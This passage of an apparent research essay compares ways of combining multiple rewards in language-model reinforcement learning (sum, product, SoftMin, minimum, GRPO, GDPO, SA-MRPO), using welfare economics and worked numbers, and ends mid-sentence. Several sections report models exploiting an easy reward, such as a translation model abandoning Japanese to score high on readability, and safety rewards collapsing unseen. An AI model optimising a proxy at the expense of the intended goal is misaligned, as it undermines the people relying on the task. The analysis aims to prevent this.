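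Through repeated transfers of this kind, a small gain to the worst-off person can outweigh large losses to any number of others. One leaky transfer turns (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) into (0.21, 0.3, 0.9), and a second gives (0.22, 0.3, 0.3). The total has fallen from 2.0 to 0.82, but the axiom ranks the result at least as high as the start. More generally, Hammond (1979) proved in *Equity in Two Person Situations* that a rule that is equitable whenever only two people have a stake is equitable in every choice, provided that people's welfare functions can take any form and irrelevant alternatives don't affect the ranking.

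The plain minimum satisfies Hammond equity but ignores gains to anyone except the worst-off, so it ranks (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) equal. Leximin, which Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on. Shenoy and Martin find the same tie-breaking rule in Rawls's book. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen derives leximin from axioms that use only ordinal comparisons, which concern who is better off but not by how much. Squaring every reward therefore doesn't change leximin's ranking when all rewards are positive. According to Bosmans and Ooghe, Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies anonymity, strict Pareto optimality and Hammond equity.

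Leximin is discontinuous. Between (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2 + ε, 0.3), it ranks the second outcome higher for every positive ε, however small, but ranks it lower when ε is zero. No single number can represent such a ranking when rewards vary continuously, so an algorithm that maximises one number can't use leximin directly.

No rule that satisfies Hammond equity can be both continuous and strictly Pareto optimal. Suppose two rewards are $(a, b)$ with $a < b$. For small $ε > 0$, Hammond equity ranks $(a + ε, a + 2ε)$ at least as high as $(a, b)$, since the lower reward rises and the higher one falls but stays above it. As $ε$ shrinks to zero, continuity requires $(a, a)$ to rank at least as high as $(a, b)$, but strict Pareto optimality requires $(a, b)$ to rank higher. The minimum gives up strict Pareto optimality, and leximin gives up continuity.

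SoftMin keeps both but gives up Hammond equity, so it limits how much the higher reward may fall in exchange for a gain in the lower one. If the two rewards differ by $d$, a tiny gain in the lower one can offset a loss up to $e^{kd}$ times as large in the higher one. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 with sharpness $k = 5$, the limit is about 55 to 1. For the product, it is 9 to 1, the ratio of the two rewards.

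### Harsanyi's objection and the replies

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argues that maximin, the principle of choosing the option with the best worst case, leads to absurd decisions. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the tedious job, however unlikely a crash is, and applied consistently it would also rule out ever crossing a street.

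His other examples concern the distribution of welfare. In one, a society can use spare resources either to teach advanced mathematics to a gifted person, A, or to give remedial training to B, who has a severe learning disability and would benefit only slightly. Suppose the teaching leads to welfare levels of 0.9 for A and 0.20 for B, and the training leads to 0.6 for A and 0.21 for B. The training is better under the minimum rule, even though it leaves A 0.3 lower than the teaching would and B only 0.01 higher. The teaching gives both a higher average and a higher product.

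A third example is weaker. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, and one of them also has terminal cancer. Harsanyi takes the difference principle to require treating the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whichever patient goes untreated will presumably die. If death is equally bad for both, the lowest welfare is the same whoever gets the drug, and leximin requires treating the otherwise healthy patient because that patient gains more.

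Harsanyi proposes that people in the original position should assume an equal chance of ending up as each member of society and maximise their expected utility, which leads to the highest average utility. He argues that choosing by maximin amounts to believing they will almost certainly end up worst off, and he sees no rational basis for that belief.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and defended the first without relying on the second. This distinction answers the Chicago example well. It also makes the example a weak objection to using the minimum over reward dimensions, because a response receives all its rewards together, so there is no uncertainty about which one will occur.

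Rawls also says that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it doesn't apply to doctors and their patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi answers that his examples don't depend on scale. A health service can face the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, and Rawls gives no reason why moral principles should change once the number of people passes some threshold. Harsanyi seems right about this.

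Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals and that neither made an error in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity, Harsanyi's expresses impersonality, and whether to allow probabilities depends on which ideal one accepts. Harsanyi's framework still allows some concern for inequality. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (2011) derives a wider family of welfare functions within it and identifies the extra axiom that makes the impartial observer averse to unequal outcomes.

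None of these replies makes the education example easy to accept, and it is even harder to accept for reward dimensions, because no person has a claim to the extra 0.01. SoftMin is a compromise. In this example, it chooses the teaching when $k$ is below about 6.5 and the training when $k$ is higher.

### Deriving SoftMin from a welfare function

Atkinson (1970) measured inequality by asking what income, if everyone had it, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution. He called it the equally distributed equivalent. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, start from a welfare function that adds up $f(r_i)$ over all people, where $f$ is an increasing function. The equally distributed equivalent for $n$ people is then

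$$E(r) = f^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(r_i)\Big).$$

If $f$ is a straight line, $E$ is the ordinary average. If $f$ bends downwards, gains count for less at higher incomes, and $E$ falls below the average whenever incomes are unequal.

The Kolm–Atkinson family uses $f(r) = r^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, with $\ln r$ at $\eta = 1$. Its equally distributed equivalent is the power mean of order $1 - \eta$, so $\eta = 0$ gives the arithmetic mean and $\eta = 1$ gives the geometric mean. At $\eta = 3$, giving a dollar to someone is worth taking up to $2^3 = 8$ dollars from a person twice as rich. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite surveys in which $\eta$ averaged 2.9 among students and 3.27 in Ontario. Nash welfare corresponds to $\eta = 1$, so these respondents were considerably more averse to income inequality than it implies.

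The Kolm–Pollak family, which *Inequality and welfare* credits to Kolm (1976) and Pollak (1971), uses $f(r) = -e^{-kr}$. Its inverse is $f^{-1}(z) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln(-z)$, and substituting both into $E$ gives

$$E(r) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k r_i}\Big) = S_k(r).$$

SoftMin is exactly the Kolm–Pollak equally distributed equivalent, and its sharpness $k$ is the economists' coefficient of inequality aversion. The equivalence requires the factor $1/n$. If every reward equals $c$, SoftMin returns $c$ with the factor and $c - (\ln n)/k$ without it. Without the factor, adding another equally good reward would therefore lower the score.

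*Electric Vehicles Limit Equitable Access to Essential Services During Blackouts* (2024) gives the Kolm–Pollak formula with the same factor but without the minus sign in the exponent. This looks like a misprint, since a population in which everyone has $c$ would then score $-c$. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the measure to travel distances, for which high values are bad, so it ranges from the average distance to the longest one.

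SoftMin can also be interpreted in terms of risk. If a person whose utility for a reward $r$ is $-e^{-kr}$ faces Harsanyi's lottery, with an equal chance of receiving each $r_i$, SoftMin is the guaranteed reward they would value as much as the lottery. As $k$ approaches 0, they come to care only about the average, as Harsanyi recommended, and as $k$ grows, they come to care only about the worst case. Montero and colleagues say that this kind of risk-sensitive decision theory inspired their training method.

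Harsanyi would have objected to adding risk aversion when the $r_i$ are people's utilities. He held that a utility function estimated from someone's choices between gambles already measures how much each outcome matters to them. A format score isn't estimated this way, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Treating a distribution as a gamble doesn't by itself favour SoftMin. *On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'* (2012) uses methods for ranking risky prospects to rank income distributions, and arrives at two rankings, one by the minimum and one by the geometric mean.

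### How far one reward can fall

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose choosing the degree of inequality aversion by considering two people, Ana and Ben, who start with the same income $y$. Ben's income then rises without limit, and the question is how much Ana can lose before social welfare falls below its starting level.

Under a Kolm–Atkinson function with $\eta$ at or below 1, Ana can lose everything. This includes Nash welfare, where a large enough income for Ben can offset even a very small income for Ana, as long as hers is above zero. She keeps at least half of her income with $\eta = 2$, and at least about 70% with $\eta = 3$. Under a Kolm–Pollak function, she never loses more than $(\ln 2)/k$ if one other person's income rises without limit, or $(\ln 3)/k$ if two other people's incomes do. With $k = 5$ and one other person, that limit is about 0.139.

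These results overstate SoftMin's advantage when rewards cannot exceed 1. If both rewards start at 0.5 and the first rises to 1, the second can fall to the following levels before the aggregate drops below its starting value.

| Aggregation rule | Lowest acceptable second reward |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 |
| SoftMin, k = 1 | 0.17 |
| Product | 0.25 |
| SoftMin, k = 5 | 0.37 |
| Minimum | 0.50 |

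With this starting point and ceiling, SoftMin protects the second reward better than the product does only if $k$ exceeds about 1.9.

SoftMin's protection is weakest when all rewards are low. Under the Kolm–Pollak family, Ana can lose her entire income if she starts at or below $(\ln 2)/k$, which Fleurbaey and Zambrano regard as a possibly serious disadvantage. Similarly, SoftMin with $k = 5$ scores (1, 0) at 0.137 and (0.1, 0.1) at 0.1, so it ranks a complete collapse of the second reward above two low but equal rewards. The product scores (1, 0) at 0 and ranks it lower. Policies often start training with low rewards, so a value of $k$ that looks strict for good policies may be too lenient at the start.

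### Bounds and the variance approximation

SoftMin's distance from the minimum has a simple bound. Let $m$ be the lowest of $n$ rewards. The term $e^{-km}$ is the largest in the sum, and every term is positive, so

$$e^{-km} \le \sum_i e^{-k r_i} \le n e^{-km}.$$

Dividing by $n$, taking logarithms and multiplying by $-1/k$ (which reverses the inequalities) gives

$$m \le S_k(r) \le m + \frac{\ln n}{k}.$$

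SoftMin equals $m$ when all rewards are equal and gets close to the upper bound when all but one are very high. To guarantee a score within 0.1 of the minimum, $k$ must be about 7 for two rewards and about 28 for 17 rewards, the largest number that Montero and colleagues use. If $k$ stays fixed, the score can rise further above the minimum as a designer adds rewards, since one low reward among 17 lowers the score less than one low reward among two.

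For small $k$, SoftMin is roughly the average minus a penalty for spread. Write each reward as $r_i = \mu + \delta_i$, where $\mu$ is the average, so that the deviations $\delta_i$ sum to zero. Taking $\mu$ out of the formula and using $e^x \approx 1 + x + x^2/2$ gives

$$S_k(r) = \mu - \frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k\delta_i}\Big) \approx \mu - \frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{2}\Big) \approx \mu - \frac{k}{2}\sigma^2,$$

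where $\sigma^2$ is the variance across the reward dimensions of a single response. The linear term disappears because the deviations sum to zero, and the last step uses $\ln(1 + x) \approx x$.

The approximation is accurate only when $k$ times the rewards' deviations from their mean is small. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. With $k = 1$, the approximation gives 0.42, against an exact value of 0.422. With $k = 5$ it gives 0.10 against 0.235, and with $k = 20$ it gives −1.1, far below the lowest reward.

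Montero and colleagues also train with an explicit penalty, $\mu - \beta\sigma^2$. It can violate Pareto optimality, which SoftMin never does. Raising reward $j$ by a small amount changes the penalised score at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(1 - 2\beta(r_j - \mu)\big),$$

which is negative once $r_j$ exceeds the average by more than $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 3$, for example, improving (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1) lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.02. SoftMin with the corresponding sharpness, $k = 6$, raises it from 0.1 to about 0.21. The explicit penalty can therefore discourage a policy from improving its best reward even when nothing else gets worse.

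### Which changes of scale alter the ranking

Let response A have rewards (0.9, 0.2) and response B have (0.5, 0.4). Each cell below gives the aggregate for A, then for B.

| Aggregation rule | Original | Second reward × 5 | Both rewards + 1 | Both rewards ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.95, 1.25 | 1.55, 1.45 | 0.11, 0.09 |
| Product | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.90, 1.00 | 2.28, 2.10 | 0.0072, 0.0080 |
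| SoftMin, k = 5 | 0.333, 0.444 | 0.944, 0.639 | 1.333, 1.444 | 0.098, 0.090 |
| Minimum | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.2, 1.4 | 0.04, 0.08 |

Rescaling a reward again leaves the product's ranking unchanged, but adding the same constant to both rewards can change it. Adding 1 to both rewards doesn't affect SoftMin's ranking, because the constant factors out of the exponentials and raises each score by exactly 1. Multiplying the second reward by 5, however, changes SoftMin's ranking and puts A ahead.

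Fleurbaey and Zambrano state that multiplying all incomes by a constant multiplies the Kolm–Atkinson equivalent by that constant, while adding a constant to all incomes adds the same constant to the Kolm–Pollak equivalent.

Dividing both rewards by 5 also reverses SoftMin's ranking but leaves the other three unchanged. It has the same effect on SoftMin's ranking as keeping the rewards and lowering $k$ from 5 to 1. The right value of $k$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a value tuned for scores from 0 to 1 would be a hundred times too large for scores from 0 to 100. SoftMin depends more on this scale than any of the other three rules. Adding a different constant to each reward does not change the arithmetic mean's ranking, and applying the same increasing transformation to all rewards does not change the minimum's.

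SoftMin can handle negative rewards, but the rewards must still share a zero point. Adding a constant $c$ to one reward multiplies its exponential by $e^{-kc}$. With $k = 5$ and $c = 0.5$, this shrinks its term in the sum to about 8% of its original size. Separate reward models have different, arbitrary zeros, so a designer has to align their scores before applying SoftMin. Montero and colleagues do this by standardising each reward within the group of responses, which makes a reward low only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. A response can then get a good standardised safety score even when every response in the group is unsafe.

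### Exponentiating the rewards first

SoftMin, Nash welfare and the arithmetic mean are connected through the power means of $e^{r_i}$. For order $-k$,

$$\ln M_{-k}(e^r) = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k r_i}\Big)^{-1/k} = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k r_i}\Big) = S_k(r).$$

At order 0, the power mean ranks outcomes by their product. But the product of exponentiated rewards is

$$\prod_i e^{r_i} = e^{\sum_i r_i},$$

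and this ranks outcomes exactly as the plain sum or average of the original rewards does.

Exponentiating rewards before multiplying them makes negative rewards positive, but it removes the protection Nash welfare offers against one reward collapsing to 0. A reward of 0 becomes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. For example, the product of the original rewards ranks (0.4, 0.4) above (1, 0). After exponentiating, the products are $e^{0.8} \approx 2.23$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, so (1, 0) ranks higher.

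The label "Nash" can be misleading. Montero and colleagues place GDPO, which averages standardised rewards, at the "geometric/Nash" point of their family. The label is correct for the exponentiated scores, but GDPO still lets a high standardised reward compensate fully for a low one.

When all rewards are positive, averaging their logarithms gives the same ranking as Nash welfare. SoftMin of the logarithms is instead the logarithm of the power mean of order $-k$ of the original rewards. This rule is stricter than Nash welfare, because low rewards reduce the score more. With $k = 1$, the power mean is the harmonic mean, which gives (0.9, 0.1) a score of 0.18, compared with 0.3 for the geometric mean. Unlike Nash welfare, the stricter rule can rank outcomes differently when a single reward is rescaled.

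## What happens when one reward is much easier than another

Suppose a policy divides its effort between an easy reward and a hard one, and the same effort raises the easy reward three times as much. If the policy puts a share $x$ of its effort into the easy reward and the rest into the hard one, the easy reward equals $3x$ and the hard reward equals $1 - x$.

### Where each rule divides the effort

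The sum of the rewards, $3x + (1 - x) = 1 + 2x$, is highest at $x = 1$, where the easy reward is 3 and the hard reward is 0. The product, $3x(1 - x)$, has the derivative $3(1 - 2x)$, so it peaks at $x = 1/2$, where the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. The minimum is highest where the two rewards are equal, which happens at $x = 1/4$, where both are 0.75.

SoftMin is highest where $e^{-3kx} + e^{-k(1-x)}$ is lowest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

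$$3e^{-3kx} = e^{-k(1-x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\ln 3}{4k}.$$

With $k = 5$, $x$ is about 0.305, and the rewards are (0.91, 0.70). The share $x$ grows as $k$ falls and reaches 1 at $k = (\ln 3)/3 \approx 0.37$. For any smaller $k$, SoftMin leaves the hard reward at 0, just as the sum does.

Now let the easy reward be $30x$ instead of $3x$.

| Aggregation rule | Share $x$ with $3x$ | Rewards | Share $x$ with $30x$ | Rewards |
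|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | (3, 0) | 1 | (30, 0) |
| Product | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (15, 0.5) |
| SoftMin, k = 5 | 0.305 | (0.91, 0.70) | 0.054 | (1.63, 0.95) |
| Minimum | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.032 | (0.97, 0.97) |

The product still peaks at one half, because the extra factor of 10 multiplies it equally at every $x$. SoftMin moves most of the effort to the hard reward. Which split is better depends on where the factor of 10 came from. If the easy reward really did become ten times easier, 5% of the effort now earns more of that reward than half the effort did before, so it makes sense to put the rest into the hard one. If someone only changed the scale from 0–3 to 0–30, the task hasn't changed, and SoftMin's new split is an artefact of the units.

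In general, if the easy reward is $ax$, SoftMin collapses the hard one when $k$ is below $(\ln a)/a$. This threshold is never higher than $1/e \approx 0.37$, so in this example any $k$ above $1/e$ prevents a complete collapse, however large $a$ is.

The example makes the sum look worse than it often is, partly because it assumes constant returns to effort. With diminishing returns, such as rewards of $3\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{1-x}$, the sum is highest at $x = 0.9$, where the hard reward is still 0.32. The example also allows the easy reward to reach 3, whereas rewards in language-model training are often capped at 1. With that cap and constant returns, the sum and the product are both highest at $x = 1/3$, where the rewards are (1, 0.67), because more effort can go to the hard reward once the easy one reaches its cap. A learner that improves step by step may still reduce the hard reward before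 it reaches that point.

### The weight on each reward

The four rules differ in how fast the aggregate rises when one reward rises slightly. This rate is the reward's marginal weight. For reward $j$ out of $n$, differentiating each rule gives

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{log of the product: } \frac{1}{r_j}, \qquad \text{SoftMin: } \frac{e^{-k r_j}}{\sum_i e^{-k r_i}}.$$

The minimum puts a weight of 1 on the lowest reward and 0 on the rest. The table below shows the lower reward's share of the total weight.

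| Rewards | Average | Product | SoftMin, k = 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 50% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| (0.09, 0.01) | 50% | 90% | 60% | 100% |

The relative weights depend on the ratio between the rewards under the product, and on the difference between them under SoftMin. This explains the splits in the effort example. Moving a little effort from the hard reward to the easy one gains three units for every unit lost, so the best split is where the hard reward has three times the weight. Under the product, the easy reward is then three times as high as the hard one, while under SoftMin it is higher by $(\ln 3)/k$, which is 0.22 for $k = 5$. If the easy reward is $30x$ instead, it ends up 30 times as high under the product but only 0.68 higher under SoftMin.

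The product still lets a gain in one reward compensate for a loss in another, but in proportional terms. Halving one reward while doubling another leaves the product unchanged, no matter how low the first one already is. For example, the outcomes (100, 0.01) and (1, 1) both have a product of 1. SoftMin with $k = 5$ scores them at about 0.149 and 1. Raising the 100 further would barely change the 0.149, because SoftMin never exceeds the lowest reward by more than $(\ln 2)/k$. This weakness of the product matters much less if no reward can exceed 1, because the product is then never higher than the lowest reward.

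The log-product's weights also have no upper limit (a reward of 0.001 has a weight of 1,000), whereas SoftMin's weights always add up to 1.

### Zeros, stuck rewards and noise

A high weight on the lowest reward helps only if training can raise that reward and the score is accurate.

The product gives no training signal when it is zero for every response in the group. If a model answers correctly 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer. The problem gets worse with more pass-or-fail rewards. If three of them each succeed independently 20% of the time, fewer than 1% of responses pass all three, and about 88% of groups of 16 contain none that do. Training on the sum would still favour a response that passes two checks over one that passes none. The minimum has the same problem, since it equals the product when every reward is 0 or 1. SoftMin avoids this problem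 because, with $k = 5$, it gives (1, 0) a score of 0.137 and (0, 0) a score of 0.

Another problem is a reward that no policy can raise. Suppose one of three rewards always equals 0.2, perhaps because the check behind it is broken. The minimum can then never exceed 0.2, so there is no reason to raise the other two rewards above that level. The stuck reward doesn't change how SoftMin or the product ranks responses. In SoftMin, it adds the same term to the sum of exponentials for every response. But with $k = 5$ and the other rewards at 0.6, SoftMin puts about 79% of its weight on the stuck reward, which weakens the other two relative to anything else in the objective, such as the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

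Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose five rewards each have a true value of 0.5, but the score for one is off by 0.3, so it is 0.2 half of the time and 0.8 the other half. The score is accurate on average, but it gains more weight when it is low than it loses when it is high. Its average share of the weight is 26% under the product, 29% under SoftMin with $k = 5$, and 50% under the minimum, compared with 20% when the rewards are averaged. Montero and colleagues measured the same ordering when they deliberately corrupted one score. It received 1.19 times an equal share under SoftMin and 2.10 times under the minimum.

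### How GRPO loses information and what GDPO recovers

GRPO standardises the total reward within a group of responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two responses and two pass-or-fail checks as rewards. If the first response passes neither check and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are the same and the second response gets no more reinforcement than it would for passing one check.

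GDPO standardises each reward dimension separately and adds the results. For response $j$ and dimension $i$,

$$A_i^{(j)} = \frac{r_i^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_i w_i A_i^{(j)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. A last step standardises $A$ over the whole training batch, so that its size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Before this last step, a response that passes one check more than its rival gets +0.71, and a response that passes two more gets +1.41.

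The paper claims that GDPO also separates responses with equal totals, but its example doesn't support this. The example has three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second, so every total is 1. The standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, which cancel exactly when GDPO adds them. This always happens when two equally weighted rewards have equal totals, because one reward is then a constant minus the other. GDPO can separate such responses only if the weights differ or there are more than two rewards.

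Dropping the division by the standard deviation is a simpler way to keep the distinction between one pass and two. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, where a model must write correctly structured commands for other programs. GRPO without the division never produced the correct format. Averaged over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, standard GRPO produced it 76.3% of the time and GDPO 80.7%.

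Standardising each reward separately predates GDPO. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because GRPO tends to follow whichever reward varies most. The paper shows that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the final advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising them separately makes both correlations 0.71.

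In their translation experiment, they trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. Over the test set, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Standardising the rewards separately gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model judge preferred the GRPO translations to those of the original model only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the separately standardised version.

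Standardising the rewards puts them on a common scale, but they are still added, so a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another.

### Lower weights and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn, since writing less is easier than solving harder problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO, as one might expect when the easy reward has a ceiling. Under GRPO, correctness started to fall again after about 400 steps.

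With a sum, lowering the weight on the easy reward can only change which reward drops to zero. In the effort example, a weight $w$ on the easy reward turns the sum into $3wx + (1 - x)$, which is largest at $x = 1$ for every $w$ above 1/3 and at $x = 0$ for every $w$ below 1/3. With the product, changing the weight shifts effort gradually between the rewards, since $(3x)^w(1-x)^{1-w}$ peaks at $x = w$.

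The threshold was less sharp in the experiment. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. They conclude that weights don't reliably express priorities between rewards of very different difficulty.

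They advise making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so the model gets the length reward only if its answer is also correct.

| Training of the 7B model | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

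Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the original model's accuracy, with some loss of control over length. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a three-point difference is about one problem. But conditioning also raised GDPO's accuracy on two of the other four benchmarks and lowered it on only one.

The conditional reward is closely related to the product. With pass-or-fail rewards, "short and correct" is exactly the product of the two rewards, so the total becomes

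$$r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{correct}}\, r_{\text{length}}.$$

Suppose one reward is 1 for a correct answer and the other is 1 for a short answer. Adding the correctness reward to the product of the two gives a wrong answer 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer 1, and a short correct answer 2. The plain sum would give a short wrong answer and a long correct one the same score of 1. The product alone would give a long correct answer 0, the same as a wrong one, so there would be no signal for solving the problem when every correct answer is too long. Unlike the product or SoftMin, adding correctness requires the designer to know in advance which reward is harder and be willing to rank it first.

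### Failures that every response shares

Standardising scores within a group preserves how the responses compare with each other but discards how high the scores are overall. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for accuracy and all score 0 for safety. The accuracy scores standardise to +1, +1, −1 and −1. The safety scores have no spread, so by the convention in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* each response gets a standardised score of zero. The standardised scores would be the same if all four responses had been perfectly safe, so GDPO treats a group that fails completely on safety the same as one that succeeds completely.

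Applying a stricter rule to the standardised scores doesn't help, because standardising has already removed the information. Taking the minimum, for example, gives 0 for the two accurate responses and −1 for the others, so before any further rescaling, training discourages the inaccurate responses without encouraging the accurate ones. SoftMin with $k = 1$ gives 0.38 for the accurate responses and −0.62 for the others.

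Standardising the scores also makes partial failures hard to see. Safety scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 become +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the rest, as do scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

Applying the rule to the raw rewards doesn't help when no response in the group is safe, because no aggregation rule can teach the model to be safer from responses that all have the same safety reward. The raw minimum and the raw product are 0 for all four responses, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Raw SoftMin with $k = 5$ gives 0.137 to the accurate responses and 0 to the others. GRPO then standardises these to +1 and −1, so the model learns accuracy while safety stays at 0.

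Raw rewards help when the responses differ on both dimensions, because a product or SoftMin of raw rewards puts more weight on a dimension where rewards are low. After standardisation, a safety score that averages 0.05 starts with the same influence as one that averages 0.95.

A collapse can therefore sustain itself. If 2% of responses are safe, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no safe response and give no signal about safety. When exactly one response in a group is safe, its standardised score is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, so it gets strong reinforcement. But if the rate drops to 0.1%, more than 98% of groups contain no safe response. The standardised scores average zero whatever the rate, so a designer has to track the raw average of each reward to notice the collapse.

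### Weights that change during training

Standardising also causes a problem when a reward is nearly saturated, meaning close to its maximum for every response. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and two rewards, one hard and one nearly saturated. Only one response succeeds on the hard reward, which gives it a standardised score of +1.73. It is 0.05 below the average on the saturated reward, which becomes −1.41 because the spread there is tiny. A second response fails on the hard reward, for −0.58, but is 0.05 above the average on the saturated one, for +1.41. The totals are 0.32 for the first response and 0.83 for the second, so the response that failed on the hard reward ranks higher because of what is probably noise.

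Several methods from 2025 and 2026 respond by changing the weights as training proceeds. The method in *Learn What's Left*, SA-MRPO (August 2026), measures how saturated each reward is. It takes the average of reward $i$ over the whole batch and expresses it as a fraction $s_i$ of the reward's possible range. The weight on that reward's standardised scores then becomes

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i(1 - s_i)^{\gamma},$$

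where $\gamma$ controls how strongly saturation counts, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a length reward that averages 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.11, and a correctness reward that averages 0.4 gets 0.68, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1. For the same averages, the ratio of marginal weights would be about 2.4 to 1 under the product and 16 to 1 under SoftMin with $k = 5$.

Apart from the standardising step, these are the marginal weights of a rule that penalises each reward's shortfall from its maximum, raised to the power $\gamma + 1$. SA-MRPO therefore needs a known maximum for each reward, whereas the product needs a known zero. As $\gamma$ grows very large, the rule approaches the minimum. Because SA-MRPO uses the batch average, it also recovers some of the information about reward levels that group standardising discards. It doesn't help in a group where every response fails,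 since a score of zero stays zero under any weight.

*Learn What's Left* compares several methods of training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct, short answers. The accuracies below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
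| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The length reward was already at its maximum for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, yet GDPO cut the average length to less than half of that and lost five points of accuracy. This fits the account of noise in a saturated reward but doesn't prove it. SA-MRPO was the only method with higher average accuracy than the original model. It led SAW by 2.5 points, but with standard deviations of about two points across two or three training runs, it's uncertain which is better. On the mathematics problems used for training, raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899.

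In a second set of results, on general mathematical reasoning, SA-MRPO did better than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. Its answers broke the length limit more often than GDPO's in 10 of them, though never in more than 1.7% of cases. On code generation, SA-MRPO raised the share of tests passed on three of four benchmarks, by at most 2.3 points.

SAW sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Combined with GDPO, this comes close to Nash welfare. GDPO divides a response's deviation from the group mean by the standard deviation, and SAW multiplies the result by the standard deviation over the mean. If the spread within groups is similar to the spread across the batch, the standard deviations cancel, leaving

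$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} = \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\mu_i}.$$

The log-product also divides by the mean when it is applied to each reward's average, that is, to the welfare of expected returns. Like the product, SAW needs a zero point, which He and colleagues set by subtracting each reward's lowest possible value. The gap between SAW and GDPO in the table is therefore some indirect evidence for Nash-like weights. In He and colleagues' own tool-calling experiments, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy only slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.6% to 36.6% for one with 3 billion.

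Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, weight each standardised reward by its standard deviation within the group, on the grounds that a reward with more spread carries a stronger signal. But multiplying a standardised score by its standard deviation undoes the standardising:

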